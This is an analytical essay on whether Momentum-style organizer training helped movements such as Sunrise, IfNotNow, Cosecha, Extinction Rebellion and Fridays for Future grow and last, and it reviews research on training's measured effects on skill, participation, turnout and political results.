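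Lawrence thinks the founders underestimated how much of Sunrise's energy came from the Sanders campaign. He also blames the vagueness of their main demand, the Green New Deal. Momentum had encouraged them to put off arguments about policy, and the loose definition had appealed to many different people and prevented disputes among members. When Biden won the nomination, members had to decide what they would settle for without ever having agreed on what they wanted.

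Jaye and Lawrence compare the movement's rapid growth to leaves that withered in March 2020 because the movement had too few roots. Stronger local groups would probably have coped better, since people who know one another can keep working together by phone. But the pandemic also stopped other groups from meeting, and no amount of training would have won Sanders the nomination. Jaye and Lawrence still think the plan would have achieved something good without COVID.

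### The case for mass protest

Mark and Paul Engler told Karlin, who interviewed them for Truthout, that mass protest works best together with long-term organizing, and they have never claimed that it is enough by itself. Their 2014 article *Would Saul Alinsky Break His Own Rules?* described community organizers who were becoming interested in using both. Their website, Democracy Uprising, lists momentum-driven organizing as one model alongside base-building, election work and mutual aid.

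On this view, Sunrise did its own job and should have left the rest to others. In 2019 it turned to unions and other progressive groups for help with policy, with what Lawrence calls mixed results. This division of labor has limits, because allies can draft a law for Sunrise but can't give the members of its hubs a reason to come back the next month.

Sunrise's results are a better defense. In 2018, by Lawrence's account, moderate Democrats hardly treated climate change as a top issue. Two years later it was among the top three priorities for most of the party's congressional candidates, and 20 of its 25 presidential candidates had endorsed the main policies of the Green New Deal. In August 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Lawrence and Jaye call the law Sunrise's biggest legislative victory, but they also say that losing so many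 members along the way was its biggest defeat.

It is hard to say how much of this Sunrise caused. Sunrise Movement's *We're a movement of young people fighting to stop the climate crisis* claims that the law would have been impossible without Sunrise. Lawrence also credits fires, floods and the worldwide school strikes. Stokes (2026), in *'Drops in the ocean can make waves'*, gives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a larger part than Sunrise usually gives her. She had already campaigned on a Green New Deal, and she told the protesters in Nancy Pelosi's office that they needed a clear demand and suggested that one.

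Even if Sunrise deserves only part of the credit, that is a lot for an organization that twelve young people founded in 2017. If Jaye and Lawrence could go back to 2019, they would still run the federal campaign, but they would put more money and time into local organizing.

### Sunrise since 2021

Sunrise continued to add hubs after its founders thought it had begun to weaken. Illinois Tech Magazine reported more than 300 hubs and 104 employees, and Fortune's *Sara Blazevic and Varshini Prakash* put the hub count at nearly 500 in 2021. By October 2025, Sunrise had more than 100 hubs, according to The Intercept (2025).

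| Year | Hubs | Paid staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, before the sit-in | About 20 | About 12 |
| 2019 | Hundreds | More than 50 |
| 2020 | More than 300 | More than 100 |
| 2021 | Nearly 500 | – |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 100, with a planned cut to 65 |
| 2025 | More than 100 | – |

The number of hubs is a poor guide to the movement's strength, since a hub can stay on a list long after its members have stopped meeting. Sunrise may also have changed what it counts. But a fall from more than 400 hubs to somewhat over 100 in three years is too large to be due only to how they were counted.

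Sunrise rebuilt using frontloading, one of Momentum's methods. A new team spent more than a year frontloading a second version of the movement, and Sunrise Movement's *MEMO* (2021) says most of the team were working class and most were people of color. The youngest was 16. The team proposed city and state campaigns, and members were to vote on the plan. Sunrise Movement's *The moment we’re in* admits that the organization had lacked a clear way of making decisions, and lists internal democracy and leadership development among four major changes.

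Sunrise had to make these changes with fewer people. Sunrise Movement told its members that 29 employees accepted payments to leave in March 2022, under a process worked out with the union. When Sunrise announced its new strategy that December, Prakash held up the anti-abortion movement as an example because it had organized locally for decades before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. She said Sunrise could not keep using the same tactics, according to Common Dreams (2022). One of the new campaigns, for a Green New Deal for Schools, had its first success in November 2023, after students at Fairview High School in Boulder, Colorado, had campaigned for months. Common Dreams (2023) reported that their school board had promised cleaner energy, better climate teaching and more routes into union jobs.

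In early 2025 Sunrise started a national campaign to make polluters pay for climate disasters. The campaign had a simple message, obvious villains and state laws it could realistically win. Yet Shiney-Ajay, by then Sunrise's executive director, describes starting it as "like pulling teeth" in *Rising to the Moment*. She found that neither young people nor hubs wanted to join, because they were more worried about President Trump's use of power. Sunrise already had years of recruiting experience, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difficulty. Even a trained organization struggles to recruit people who care more about something else.

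That autumn Sunrise widened its aim from climate change to opposing authoritarianism. Its local hubs approved the change in September, according to InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement*, whereas a small group of leaders had settled the direction in 2019. Bravender (2025) reported in *Climate group broadens its scope* that Sunrise wanted a broad coalition that would put fighting the administration ahead of any single issue. Portside's *Youth-Led US Climate Activists Widen Focus To Fight Authoritarianism* describes plans for campus organizing, responses to immigration raids, and a mass student protest on May 1, 2028. The head of the United Auto Workers has called for a general strike that day. At Duke University, Sunrise members also took up the case of a campus bus driver who had lost his legal status and then his job of 20 years. Asking one employer to help one worker is close to the kind of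 demand a union organizer would choose.

Sunrise Movement's *2025 Impact Report* says young people are joining in record numbers. It counts 1,600 new members, 40 new hubs and more than 6,000 people trained that year. But Sunrise claimed 15,000 members in late 2019, a year after the sit-in, so either 2025 was not a record or the definition of a member has changed. The report also lists 1,300 hub events with 32,200 participants, about 25 per event.

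Sunrise and many other groups protested against immigration raids in Minneapolis in January 2026. Tuhus reports in *Trump DOJ Investigates Youth Climate and Left-Wing Groups* that the Justice Department has since put Sunrise and several large unions under investigation, and alleges that Sunrise supports "Antifa-associated anarchist terrorists." Sunrise's director calls the investigation an attempt to criminalize protest.

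The Philadelphia hub has about 40 members and belongs to a coalition that wants the city to spend $415 million on food, libraries, housing and other services. Two members went on a 21-day hunger strike in May 2026, and in October about ten blocked a highway exit before a basketball game. WHYY's *An ‘expression of love’ or a public nuisance?* quotes a driver who was trying to get to work and thought the protesters should inconvenience politicians instead. The mayor promised the hub a meeting after the hunger strike, but the city council had already voted to keep its surplus. The hub's demands are specific and local, as structure-based organizers recommend, but its tactics still come from mass protest. McAlevey would probably have asked how many of the people who need the food assistance would act to win it.

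### Which faults came from the teaching?

Rapid growth can't explain why Sunrise's trainers told volunteers that hubs ran themselves, why its base was narrow, or why its training lacked methods. The trainers were already saying this about hubs before Sunrise was famous, and Sunrise drew mainly on college students from the beginning. IfNotNow, which had the same teaching and grew more slowly, also found that people left its trainings without knowing what to do the following month. A training body could have helped with all three problems.

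The conflicts over pay and management began later, when the money arrived. Any organization would struggle to go from a dozen employees to more than 100 in two years. But Momentum taught people to prepare for sudden success, and it mostly prepared them for a rush of volunteers. Founders also need to decide in advance who will set strategy once there are hundreds of local groups, how those people can lose their positions, and how fast to hire if donations suddenly multiply. The founders themselves decided to keep quiet about the steering committee and to turn down local campaigns.

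Momentum may have corrected some of this, since Jaye and Lawrence direct their criticism at its early years. Ayni had also outlined an advanced course on the strengths and weaknesses of different organizing traditions, although comparing traditions is different from learning to use them. Momentum now offers coaching as well as courses, which could help trainees with problems that come up after they go home. None of this shows that Momentum teaches power analysis, organic leaders or structure tests.

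A program at Rutgers University that draws on ideas from Momentum's alumni is the clearest attempt to fill the gap. It developed its curriculum with Power Labs, a group for which Jaye later worked as a coach. Organizers spend 16 to 20 hours learning how to build teams, give members more responsibility over time and have volunteer leaders coach one another. The program's staff think "training is never enough," so groups that are serious about using the methods can then get coaching and meet with other groups monthly. This takes far more of an experienced organizer's time than a three-day retreat, so a school that wanted to avoid Sunrise's problems would need more teachers for the same number of students.

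## Did other movements grow with or without such training?

Momentum trained the founders of IfNotNow and Movimiento Cosecha in the same years as Sunrise's, but neither group became a mass movement. The largest youth climate protests, in 2019, grew out of a strike that a Swedish schoolgirl began without the support of a training institute. Momentum's course was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a movement to become large. Extinction Rebellion is an intermediate case, because its founders learned Momentum's method but did most of the preparation on their own.

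### IfNotNow

IfNotNow began during the Gaza war of 2014, when hundreds of American Jews gathered in public to say the Mourner's Kaddish, a prayer for the dead, for Palestinians and Israelis. According to IfNotNow's *Why We Organize*, the founders joined the Momentum community after the war and spent about a year working out a strategy. Freedman (2021) recounts in *What Happened to IfNotNow?* that they wanted 30,000 members within five years and an end to American Jewish support for Israel's occupation of Palestinian land. They hoped to remove the American Jewish establishment as a pillar of support for the occupation, but didn't expect to end the occupation themselves.

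At first IfNotNow grew much as Momentum's theory predicted. It had 13 trained members in the fall of 2015 and more than 1,200 by May 2017, five times as many as a year earlier. In April 2016 more than 500 people risked arrest at its Passover protests, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Anti-Israeli occupation group struggles to reconcile movement building and allyship* (2016). After Donald Trump's election that November, 500 people joined an open call, and supporters held more than 30 local protests on a single day, each with a coach and a written guide. IfNotNow's *Our history* says more than 1,000 people disrupted the 2017 conference of AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby.

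Then growth slowed. About 450 people took the training over the next year and fewer than 250 the year after, which left IfNotNow with roughly 2,000 members, a fifteenth of its goal. Freedman reports that the people running the training program were burning out. Staff also turned down a request for a training in Pittsburgh because they were struggling to support existing chapters. Dani Moscovitch's team had written the course down so that volunteers could teach it, but this evidently only eased the shortage.

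The group's "DNA" had also come to suit its members less well. The founders had taken no position on Zionism or boycotting Israel because they wanted to attract as many Jews as possible. By 2019 many young members wanted to learn about Palestinian history, but the training weekends dealt mostly with their own Jewish identity. One former member wondered whether Palestine was "just a thing that gets people in the door."

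In June 2019 IfNotNow's staff apologized to members for leaving chapters unsupported while the national office pursued its own projects. The Austin and Pittsburgh chapters left in early 2020. Austin's members complained that IfNotNow had promised decentralization but done the opposite. Sunrise's volunteers made a similar complaint at about the same time, which suggests that the problem came partly from the model the two groups shared. Pittsburgh's members objected to one of IfNotNow's fixed principles, a ban on private negotiations with Jewish leaders. Many of them knew those leaders personally in their smaller community, and after a gunman attacked the city's Tree of Life synagogue in 2018, some doubted that it was right to protest at Jewish institutions.

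IfNotNow's largest protests came much later. In October 2023 it and Jewish Voice for Peace, an older group that did not come out of Momentum, rallied in Washington for a ceasefire in Gaza. The crowd was more than a thousand according to The Washington Times (2023) and more than 5,000 according to The New Arab's *US Jewish-led protests over Gaza gain momentum as hundreds arrested*. IfNotNow had about 1,000 dues-paying members just before the war and 7,000 by May 2026, according to Nathan-Kazis. The war explains this growth better than the training does, since in 2020 IfNotNow had begun replacing its weekend course with sessions of an hour or two.

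IfNotNow helped bring the idea of putting conditions on American aid to Israel into Democratic politics, and it endorsed Jamaal Bowman in the 2020 primary in which he defeated a strong supporter of Israel. It has not ended the Jewish establishment's support for the occupation, and the campaign it joined in 2024 did not change Kamala Harris's position on the Gaza war. Its leaders concluded that they had not built enough of a base. They are now helping members of about 20 synagogues find one another and press their rabbis to oppose arms sales to Israel. Alyssa Rubin, who directs this work, calls it "a very different type of organizing than we have done in the past." The work is close to structure-based organizing, which Momentum taught least.

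### Movimiento Cosecha

Cosecha, whose name means "harvest," launched publicly at about the same time as IfNotNow. It planned to win permanent protection from deportation for all undocumented immigrants by showing how much the country depends on their work.

The day after Trump's election, the movement's student coordinator, Thais Marques, set up an online event for a call that night. About 300 people signed up and nearly 90 joined. Over the following week, Marques paired the volunteers who came forward with 50 coaches she knew through Momentum. According to the Center for the Working Poor, students on more than 100 campuses walked out nine days after the first call, including 3,000 students at Rutgers. The walkouts were an impressive use of Momentum's method, but Marques was already worried about losing the people who had signed up.

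Cosecha then prepared for a national strike on May 1, 2017. Socialist Worker's *A conference to build pro-immigrant power* describes a plan to recruit and train organizers, give politicians an ultimatum, boycott businesses and finally stop work for a day. Organizers traveled the country training local "circles" of workers. There were about 80 circles, according to In These Times' *The Upcoming May Day Strike Could Be the Biggest in Over a Decade*. Cosecha forecast hundreds of thousands of strikers in a press release, *Hundreds of Thousands To Join National “Day Without Immigrants” May Day Strike*, and planned strikes and marches in more than 40 cities. Actual turnout is hard to count because most strikers stay at home.

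A similar strike took place in February with far less preparation. ZNetwork's *Tens of Thousands Strike on Day Without Immigrants* reports that in Portland, Oregon, Spanish-language radio stations announced the date and no single organization took charge. In St. Paul, Minnesota, an organizer estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 people reached the state Capitol, although nobody had called a rally there. Fear of immigration raids had given people a reason to act. Cosecha's training may have made the May strike larger or better organized, but immigrants could clearly strike without it.

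On the day of its own strike, Cosecha told supporters that one day was "not enough" and that it was organizing for seven, according to Movimiento Cosecha's *A Day Without Immigrants* (2017). No week-long national strike followed. The group still got attention in July 2019, when its members interrupted Joe Biden during a presidential debate by chanting about the three million deportations under President Obama. Moments later, another candidate pressed Biden on the deportations, VICE reported. In New Jersey, Cosecha was one of several groups that campaigned for driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants, which the state approved in December 2019. Congress has not passed the permanent protection Cosecha wanted.

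### A later group

Black Visions Collective grew out of the Minneapolis chapter of Black Lives Matter, and in 2019 VICE listed it among the groups in which Momentum's trainers and advisers were active. The group wanted the city to move money from the police to other services. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Less than two weeks later, at a rally Black Visions had helped organize, nine of the 13 city council members promised to begin dismantling the police department.

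Few protest groups have won such a promise so quickly, and it helped that Black Visions already had organizers and a demand when the trigger event came. But in November 2021 Minneapolis voters rejected a plan to replace the department, by about 56 percent to 44, although Momentum had taught that polarization brings neutral people to a movement's side.

Some of Momentum's influence also spread through people who left the groups it had trained. Former IfNotNow members helped start Never Again Action, which blocked the entrance to an immigration jail in Rhode Island in August 2019. Freedman thinks such new projects drained IfNotNow of energy. Because people leave to start them, the size of one organization understates what its training program produced.

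### Why the results differed

Freedman argues that Momentum's method suited Otpor much better than it suited IfNotNow. Otpor's students could make Serbia ungovernable, but the occupation would continue whether or not a couple of thousand young American Jews cooperated. Max Berger, who helped found both Momentum and IfNotNow, conceded that the group had only a limited ability to cripple the system behind the occupation. Freedman also thinks the civil rights movement was a poor model for IfNotNow. Black southerners who went to jail were victims of the laws they were breaking, so their arrests caused outrage that the arrest of a white student outside a Jewish organization's office did not.

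Cosecha had more power in theory, because farms, restaurants and building sites would struggle without immigrant workers. But workers who went on strike could lose their jobs or come to the attention of immigration officers. Sunrise's supporters risked less, and they were pressuring Democratic leaders who already agreed with them about climate change and needed young people's votes. Sunrise could also recruit any young American who was worried about the climate, whereas IfNotNow was recruiting among American Jews, who make up about 2 percent of the population.

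All these groups also grew fastest after events they had not caused, such as Trump's election or a war. Sunrise came closest to creating its own trigger event, with help from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This fits Myles Horton's view that a school multiplies leaders best when a movement is already under way. Training helped IfNotNow use the alarm of late 2016 to hold more than 30 protests in a day, but it could not keep recruitment as high once the alarm faded.

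### Fridays for Future

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, skipped school to sit outside the Swedish parliament. After the Swedish election in September she returned every Friday, and students in other countries began to copy her. Fridays for Future's organizers counted more than a million strikers worldwide on March 15, 2019, and 350.org and other organizers counted 7.6 million over one week in September 2019. Even a tenth of the organizers' September figure, which included many adults, would be far more than any group Momentum trained has brought out.

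Students needed very little training to copy Thunberg's strike. A student could do it with a sign and a few friends, and everyone knew which day to strike. Much of an organizer's usual work was unnecessary because schools already bring together hundreds of people of the same age who know one another. Students recruited their classmates and planned the strikes in group chats. Thunberg's fame gave reporters a reason to cover even the smaller strikes.

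Trained organizers joined later. Established groups such as 350.org and Greenpeace helped with the September strikes, and in the United States, Sunrise's Strike Circles coached people who were planning local strikes. Fridays for Future is therefore good evidence that a mass movement can start without an incubator, but weaker evidence that one can reach millions of people without experienced help.

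Participation didn't last at that level. The pandemic closed schools in early 2020 and stopped the strikes, as it did Sunrise's plans. In Germany, where the movement was especially strong, organizers claimed 1.4 million participants on one day in September 2019, but only tens of thousands at a national strike five years later. A movement of schoolchildren also loses its most experienced members every summer, when they graduate.

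Sunrise also lost most of its hubs, even though its founders had prepared for years, and Fridays for Future still holds strikes. On this evidence, a lack of training does not explain the decline, and training did not determine whether a movement lasted or disappeared.

### Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion began as a campaign of RisingUp!, a small British network. The network's founding document (RisingUp!, 2018) sets out a plan to mobilize 3.5 percent of the population, about two million people in Britain, through "Momentum-driven organising." It takes the percentage from Erica Chenoweth's research and cites the Englers' *This Is an Uprising* as evidence for civil disobedience. It also copies Momentum's practice of keeping the essentials fixed, and rules out changes to most of its text until 2022. Extinction Rebellion's *Our Principles and Values* keeps the 3.5 percent goal and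 the reference to Momentum.

Extinction Rebellion co-founder Gail Bradbrook attended a training by Carlos Saavedra in 2017, according to The Ecologist's *Lessons from Extinction Rebellion*. She later called Momentum's model "the bible." Roger Hallam, another founder, said his "key text" was Srdja Popovic's book about Otpor's methods. The founders described their approach as scientific, but Oscar Berglund and Daniel Schmidt, who wrote a book on the movement, argue that it relied on a small body of research on civil resistance and ignored much larger fields, including most research on social movements.

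Bradbrook thinks the group's attention to grief and its "regenerative culture" (how members look after themselves and each other) mattered at least as much as theory. She also attributes much of its success to a prayer she made while taking psychedelic drugs in Costa Rica.

Extinction Rebellion's founders planned it without an incubator's guidance. From early 2016, they held six weekend meetings over two years, mostly in activists' homes. About 20 people came to each meeting, and about half of them came consistently. The group tried several small campaigns that Hallam remembers as "really rubbish," used what they learned to revise their plan, and decided in April 2018 to commit fully to Extinction Rebellion.

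Their own training program started with a 50-minute presentation called "The Talk," which Hallam and Robin Boardman gave around England and Wales. It covered climate science and the history of civil disobedience, and included a two-minute pause for people to react emotionally. The speakers ended by asking for commitments and counting them. After the first few talks, about half of the audience said they would help organize, 30 percent said they would risk arrest and 10 percent said they would go to prison. Recruits then learned to give The Talk themselves. Hallam and Boardman took this method of growth from *Rules for Revolutionaries*, the book about the Sanders campaign that Sunrise's founders had also used.

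The counts let them estimate when they would have enough people to launch. They could not know how many would keep their promises, but on October 31, 2018, more than 1,000 people came to Parliament Square, after about 500 had responded on Facebook. By then Bernie Sanders had shared an article that mentioned the event, and a United Nations report had made climate change front-page news.

Extinction Rebellion told journalists that members who planned to risk arrest also took a course in nonviolent direct action. Newcomers could take an introductory course online. But according to The Ecologist's *Lessons from Extinction Rebellion*, The Talk didn't cover how the movement should be structured, and Paul Engler pointed this out to its strategists. The founders also ignored movement ecology. They occupied Greenpeace's London office, bringing flowers, to invite its members to the launch, and their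 relations with other climate groups remained poor.

The launch still worked. On November 17, 2018, protesters occupied five bridges in central London. Four were assigned to people who had come by bus from the rest of England and Wales. The Ecologist's *How Extinction Rebellion 'reaped a whirlwind'* recounts that on one bridge a crowd of newcomers walked into the road while the team assigned to block it was still in a café. The organizers had already set April 15, 2019, as the date of the next rebellion, so the local groups that formed over the winter had something to prepare for.

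In April thousands of people blocked parts of London for two weeks, and police arrested 1,032 of them. Carvalho and Gardner's *Extinction Rebellion* reports that nearly three-quarters of the participants had been to ten demonstrations or fewer. The British Parliament declared a climate emergency soon afterward, but the government did not adopt the movement's target of net zero emissions by 2025. A second London rebellion that October drew more people but achieved less. The police had learned from April and, according to The Conversation's *Extinction Rebellion says we quit*, raided the protesters' supply hubs and banned protests in advance.

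Extinction Rebellion spread quickly because anyone who accepted its demands and principles could start a chapter. By June 2021 it had 1,165 chapters in 79 countries. Britain had 420 chapters that month and 230 in May 2024, though part of the drop may come from deleting groups that had already stopped meeting. At the end of 2022 its British leaders gave up actions that disrupt the public. Some members had left for newer groups such as Just Stop Oil, and a co-founder later helped start Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI.

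Extinction Rebellion's founders learned Momentum's methods without taking much of its staff time. Bradbrook took a course, and she and her colleagues read books that anyone could buy. That makes it hard to argue that every country or cause needs its own institute before it can have a mass movement. But someone had to work out the method and teach the course, and the founders needed two years in which they could fail and try again.

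### The earlier supply of organizers

Sunrise's founders also got training outside Momentum. In 2007 the Energy Action Coalition, an alliance of American youth climate groups, held the first national Power Shift conference, and more than 5,000 students came. About 12,000 attended the next one, in Washington in 2009. They took workshops on campaigning, lobbied Congress and went home to organize on their campuses.

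Power Shift's immediate results were disappointing. The climate bill its participants wanted died in the Senate in 2010, and no mass youth movement appeared in the next few years. But it strengthened the campus networks where students later started fossil fuel divestment campaigns, and Sunrise's founders came from those campaigns.

Sunrise may therefore owe part of its success to courses that other people had taught ten years earlier. Similarly, several of IfNotNow's founders had worked for J Street, a liberal pro-Israel lobby, or organized its student branch, and others had been in Occupy Wall Street. In both cases Momentum was teaching people who already knew how to run a campaign, so the same course might do much less for beginners.

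### Comparing the cases

| Movement | Training body | Preparation before launch | Peak turnout | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunrise | Momentum | More than a year | 1,500 in Washington in 2018 | More than 100 hubs in 2025 |
| IfNotNow | Momentum | About a year | 1,000 to 5,000 in 2023, with Jewish Voice for Peace | 7,000 members in 2026 |
| Cosecha | Momentum | Unclear | Unclear for the 2017 strike; 3,000 at one campus walkout in 2016 | Still protesting in 2019 |
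| Extinction Rebellion | None, but a founder took a course with Saavedra | Two years | Thousands in London in 2019 | 230 British chapters in 2024 |
| Fridays for Future | None | None | 7.6 million worldwide in a week in 2019, by organizers' count | Still active, with much smaller strikes |

The turnout figures are only roughly comparable. A worldwide week of school strikes will always look larger than a sit-in, and the Sunrise figure leaves out the climate strikes that Sunrise helped organize. Fridays for Future probably had higher turnout because it asked millions of students to miss a day of school, while the others mostly asked people to risk arrest or lose pay. The difference in turnout is therefore weak evidence that training makes movements smaller.

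The five cases show that training doesn't always produce a mass movement, since Cosecha had it and didn't become one, and that a movement can grow without it, as Fridays for Future did. Five cases are too few to show whether training raises a group's chances from, say, one in a hundred to one in twenty. An improvement of that size would be well worth paying for, even though most trained groups would still fail.

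Failed groups also leave few records. Hallam's early campaigns are known only because he later helped start a famous one, and the same is true of the coalitions Engler formed before Momentum. In 2019 Momentum was training several groups that planned to launch within a year, and most of them never became well known. Failed attempts by people without training are even harder to find. Many students must have protested alone outside a town hall without anyone recording it.

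## Does research show that training makes movements grow?

Training probably makes organizers more skilled, and trained activists tend to do more and stay longer. Campaigns with more training have had higher turnout, but the studies don't show that the training caused it. The evidence on political results is even weaker. Most of this research compares people or groups that had training with others that didn't, and the two probably differed before the training.

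### Who takes the course

People who spend a weekend learning to organize are already unusually committed. *Changing the Subject* (2014) interviewed central activists in Occupy Wall Street and found that the vast majority already had significant experience of activism. The paper warns that its sample included relatively few newcomers, so the true share of veterans may be lower. Still, when such people go on to organize after a training, the trainer could easily take credit for what they learned years earlier.

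Schools and funders also choose whom to train. Momentum's founders filled their first courses with people they knew, and funders usually pay for training at groups that look promising. If such a group grows, the training may have helped, or the funder may have picked a group that would have grown anyway.

The error can be large. Suppose a movement has 200 members and the 40 keenest take a course. A year later, 30 of them (75 percent) are still active, compared with 40 of the 160 who didn't take it (25 percent). The course seems to have tripled the share who stay. But if 26 of the 40 would have stayed anyway, it kept only four people. To estimate the course's effect, the school could take 80 applicants, draw lots for the 40 places, and compare the people who got in with those who didn't.

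The bias can also hide a real benefit. An organization may send its trainers to failing chapters, which will then look worse than the rest even if the trainers helped them.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Case study of a successful movement | How people used their training | That other movements had the same training and failed |
| Survey at one point in time | Whether trained people or groups differ from others | That they already differed before the training |
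| Following the same people before and after a course | How much they changed | That they would have changed without it |
| Counting trainings held before a campaign began | That the campaign's success did not attract the trainers | That trainers chose places with strong activists |
| Drawing lots among applicants | Whether the course made a difference to them | That it would do less for people who never apply |

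Survey researchers try to reduce the problem by comparing people of similar age, education and experience. This helps, but people who match on all three can still differ in determination, which is much harder to measure.

### Skill

The best evidence on skill comes from the Sierra Club, whose local groups elect volunteers to run them. About half of these elected leaders, 1,624 people, filled in a questionnaire in late 2003 and early 2004 for *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010). They rated how much their Sierra Club work had improved 19 skills, such as delegating and speaking in public.

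The analysis covered about 850 leaders of local groups. Those who had attended more training programs in the previous five years reported more improvement, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, years of activism and posts in other organizations. The difference was modest. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a leader who had attended twice as many programs scored about an eighth of a point higher on a five-point scale. All the factors the researchers measured, including training, together explained at most 14 percent of the differences in how much improvement leaders reported.

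These leaders rated themselves, and someone who has spent several weekends on courses may not want to conclude that the courses were useless. People who are eager to improve may also both attend more courses and learn faster. But the questions asked about improvement, not ability, so a leader who had always been a good speaker would not automatically score high.

*Learning Civic Leadership* (Baggetta, Lim and colleagues, 2012), another analysis of the same survey, suggests that practice matters a great deal. The typical leader gave the Sierra Club about 15 hours a month, and time spent mobilizing other people was strongly related to improvement. One example is Michael McGinn, who chaired a Sierra Club chapter for 14 years and then, in 2009, unseated the mayor of Seattle with a campaign that had no paid staff. The paper suggests that his years in the club, which included formal and informal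 training, may have taught him how to do it.

This fits Paul Engler's rule of thumb that people learn most of a skill by doing it. It also makes the effect of a course harder to isolate, since trained people often get more responsible jobs and then learn from those jobs. Training probably does improve organizers' skills, but a three-day retreat with little to do afterward may not improve them much.

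### Participation

Sociologists have studied James Lawson's nonviolence workshops in Nashville, Tennessee, in unusual detail. Lawson, for whom the James Lawson Institute is named, began holding them in 1958. Nashville's movement became famous for its lunch counter sit-ins, and some of the activists it trained joined the Freedom Rides.

For *“Movement Schools” and Dialogical Diffusion of Nonviolent Praxis* (2012), Isaac, Cornfield and colleagues interviewed participants. They call the Nashville workshops a movement school because activists learned nonviolent methods there and carried them to places where the movement had not yet taken hold. *How Movements (Sometimes) Move* (2024) compares Nashville to a military base that sent disciplined teams out on missions. By this account, the workshops helped the movement spread well beyond the people who attended them.

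*Preparation Pathways and Movement Participation* (2016) comes closer to measuring an effect. It compares Nashville activists who had prepared in different ways and finds that both the workshops and earlier direct-action experience were associated with more intense and longer-lasting activism. A course may therefore give newcomers some of what veterans learned by protesting, which would be most valuable to a movement with few veterans.

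But everyone in the sample had joined the movement, so the comparison leaves out anyone who attended a workshop, decided that sit-ins were not for them and left. The samples can also be very small. *Social movements as schooling for careers* (2020), for example, traces the later careers of 23 student participants.

Lawson's workshops also had the support of a local church. He at first taught them in its basement, and its pastor, Kelly Miller Smith, had founded a local civil rights organization that year. Clark and Coy (2015) write that Smith's support gave Lawson immediate credibility, and that the church provided a way to reach people and a base in the community. Without that support, the same workshops might have produced far fewer activists.

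It is also hard to tell which parts of a workshop mattered. Slate's *The Answers Come from The People* uses audio tapes of civil rights workshops at Highlander to work out how its teachers combined methods such as conversation, role-play and direct instruction. The tapes are good evidence of how Highlander taught, but they can't show which method kept people active.

In the Sierra Club study, Andrews and colleagues examined whether groups that invest in their members attract more people. The median group had 1,091 members on its list, but only 27 took part even occasionally. The researchers scored each group on "support activities," which included training and retreats, social events and outreach to new members. Groups with higher scores did not have significantly more participants after the researchers allowed for other differences.

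Groups did have more participants if more of their volunteers gave at least five hours a week, if their leaders worked as a team, and if they organized more hikes and other outings. By the study's figures, a group one point higher on a four-point scale of outings had about a third more participants. Participation was also higher in groups that raised more money themselves, perhaps because people meet at fundraising events, but not in groups that received extra money from the Sierra Club.

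This is only weak evidence against training. The score combines training with parties and welcome events, so it could miss a benefit from the training alone. A group that is losing people may also hold a retreat to decide what to do about it, which would make retreats look useless. A course could also increase participation indirectly by producing more of the committed volunteers who lead the hikes.

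In Hahrie Han's field experiments, people did more for an organization that treated them like friends. These experiments deal with selection much better, because the experimenter decides who gets which treatment. Training institutes teach organizers to build relationships in a similar way, but the experiments tested the technique, not a training course, so they don't show how many trainees use it once they get home. Han's comparison of more active and less active chapters is less conclusive, because the more active ones may have had keener members from the start.

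People who take a course probably become somewhat more active, and good organizing can clearly raise participation. It is much less certain whether a training program raises participation across a whole group.

### Turnout

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose research is the source of Momentum's 3.5 percent figure, later examined whether training affected entire national campaigns. In *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns* (2021), they studied 68 campaigns to remove a government or win independence, nearly all from 2000 to 2013. They collected 25,265 publicly reported instances of outside help, from foreign grants to messages of solidarity.

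Only 109 of these were trainings. One was a seminar in Bratislava in March 1999, the year before Serbia's government fell. There, Slovak activists told 35 people from Serbia, Croatia and other countries how they had gotten citizens more involved in public affairs.

Campaigns whose activists had more training in the five years beforehand tended to have higher peak turnout, fewer deaths and more defections from the security forces. They were also less likely to have a violent wing. Training was the only kind of help that was consistently associated with good outcomes. Direct funding of movements was associated with lower turnout.

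Counting only the trainings held before a campaign helps because the trainers could not have known that a mass movement was coming. But they could have known which countries had active student groups and unions, and those countries might have had large protests anyway. Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison of earlier training with turnout does not adjust for any other differences between campaigns.

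The number of trainings is also small, averaging fewer than two per campaign, so a few well-documented cases could account for much of the pattern. Large protests attract more journalists and researchers, who may then find more of the trainings that preceded them. Chenoweth and Stephan call their results correlational and say they can't entirely rule out selection. They also counted legal and medical courses as training, so the figures cover more than teaching people to organize.

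The result about money deserves the same caution, because donors may be more likely to fund movements that have trouble drawing crowds. In more than 80 interviews about eight of the campaigns, Chenoweth and Stephan heard that small, flexible grants could help when local leaders decided how to spend them. Serbia's Otpor, for example, used foreign money to expand an organization it had already built.

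The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, which sponsored Chenoweth and Stephan, offers education and mentoring to activists, so it had a reason to welcome the finding about training. Chenoweth and Stephan warn that their results may not apply to reform movements or to campaigns against companies. Those categories include AI pause groups and most of the groups that American institutes train.

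The study therefore makes it more plausible that training increases turnout, but it doesn't establish by how much. It would be risky to use the study to predict how many more people a trained climate group will bring to a march.

### Political results

In the same data, campaigns that received more training at their height were more likely to succeed, but Chenoweth and Stephan point out that trainers may be drawn to campaigns that are already winning. They link earlier training to turnout and defections, which make victory more likely, but they don't link it directly to victory. They also found little evidence that outside support of any kind was necessary or sufficient for success.

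Activists credited training even where their campaigns failed. Egyptians told Chenoweth and Stephan that workshops led by Serbians, Ukrainians and South Africans had helped them build coalitions and respond to repression. The workshops may well have helped in those ways, but if people praise training whether they win or lose, their praise is weak evidence of its effect on the result.

In Sudan, some of the benefit of training may have come years after the dataset ends. The dataset counts the Sudanese uprising of 2011 to 2013 as a failure, and one activist thought the protesters had tried to copy the Arab Spring without a long-term strategy. *Sowing the Seeds of Nonviolent Action in Sudan*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), credits trainings and workshops with building networks and inspiring local organizing before the revolution that removed President Omar al-Bashir in 2019.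 But the revolution began with protests over a sharp rise in bread prices, and USIP isn't a neutral judge because it runs courses for Sudanese activists itself.

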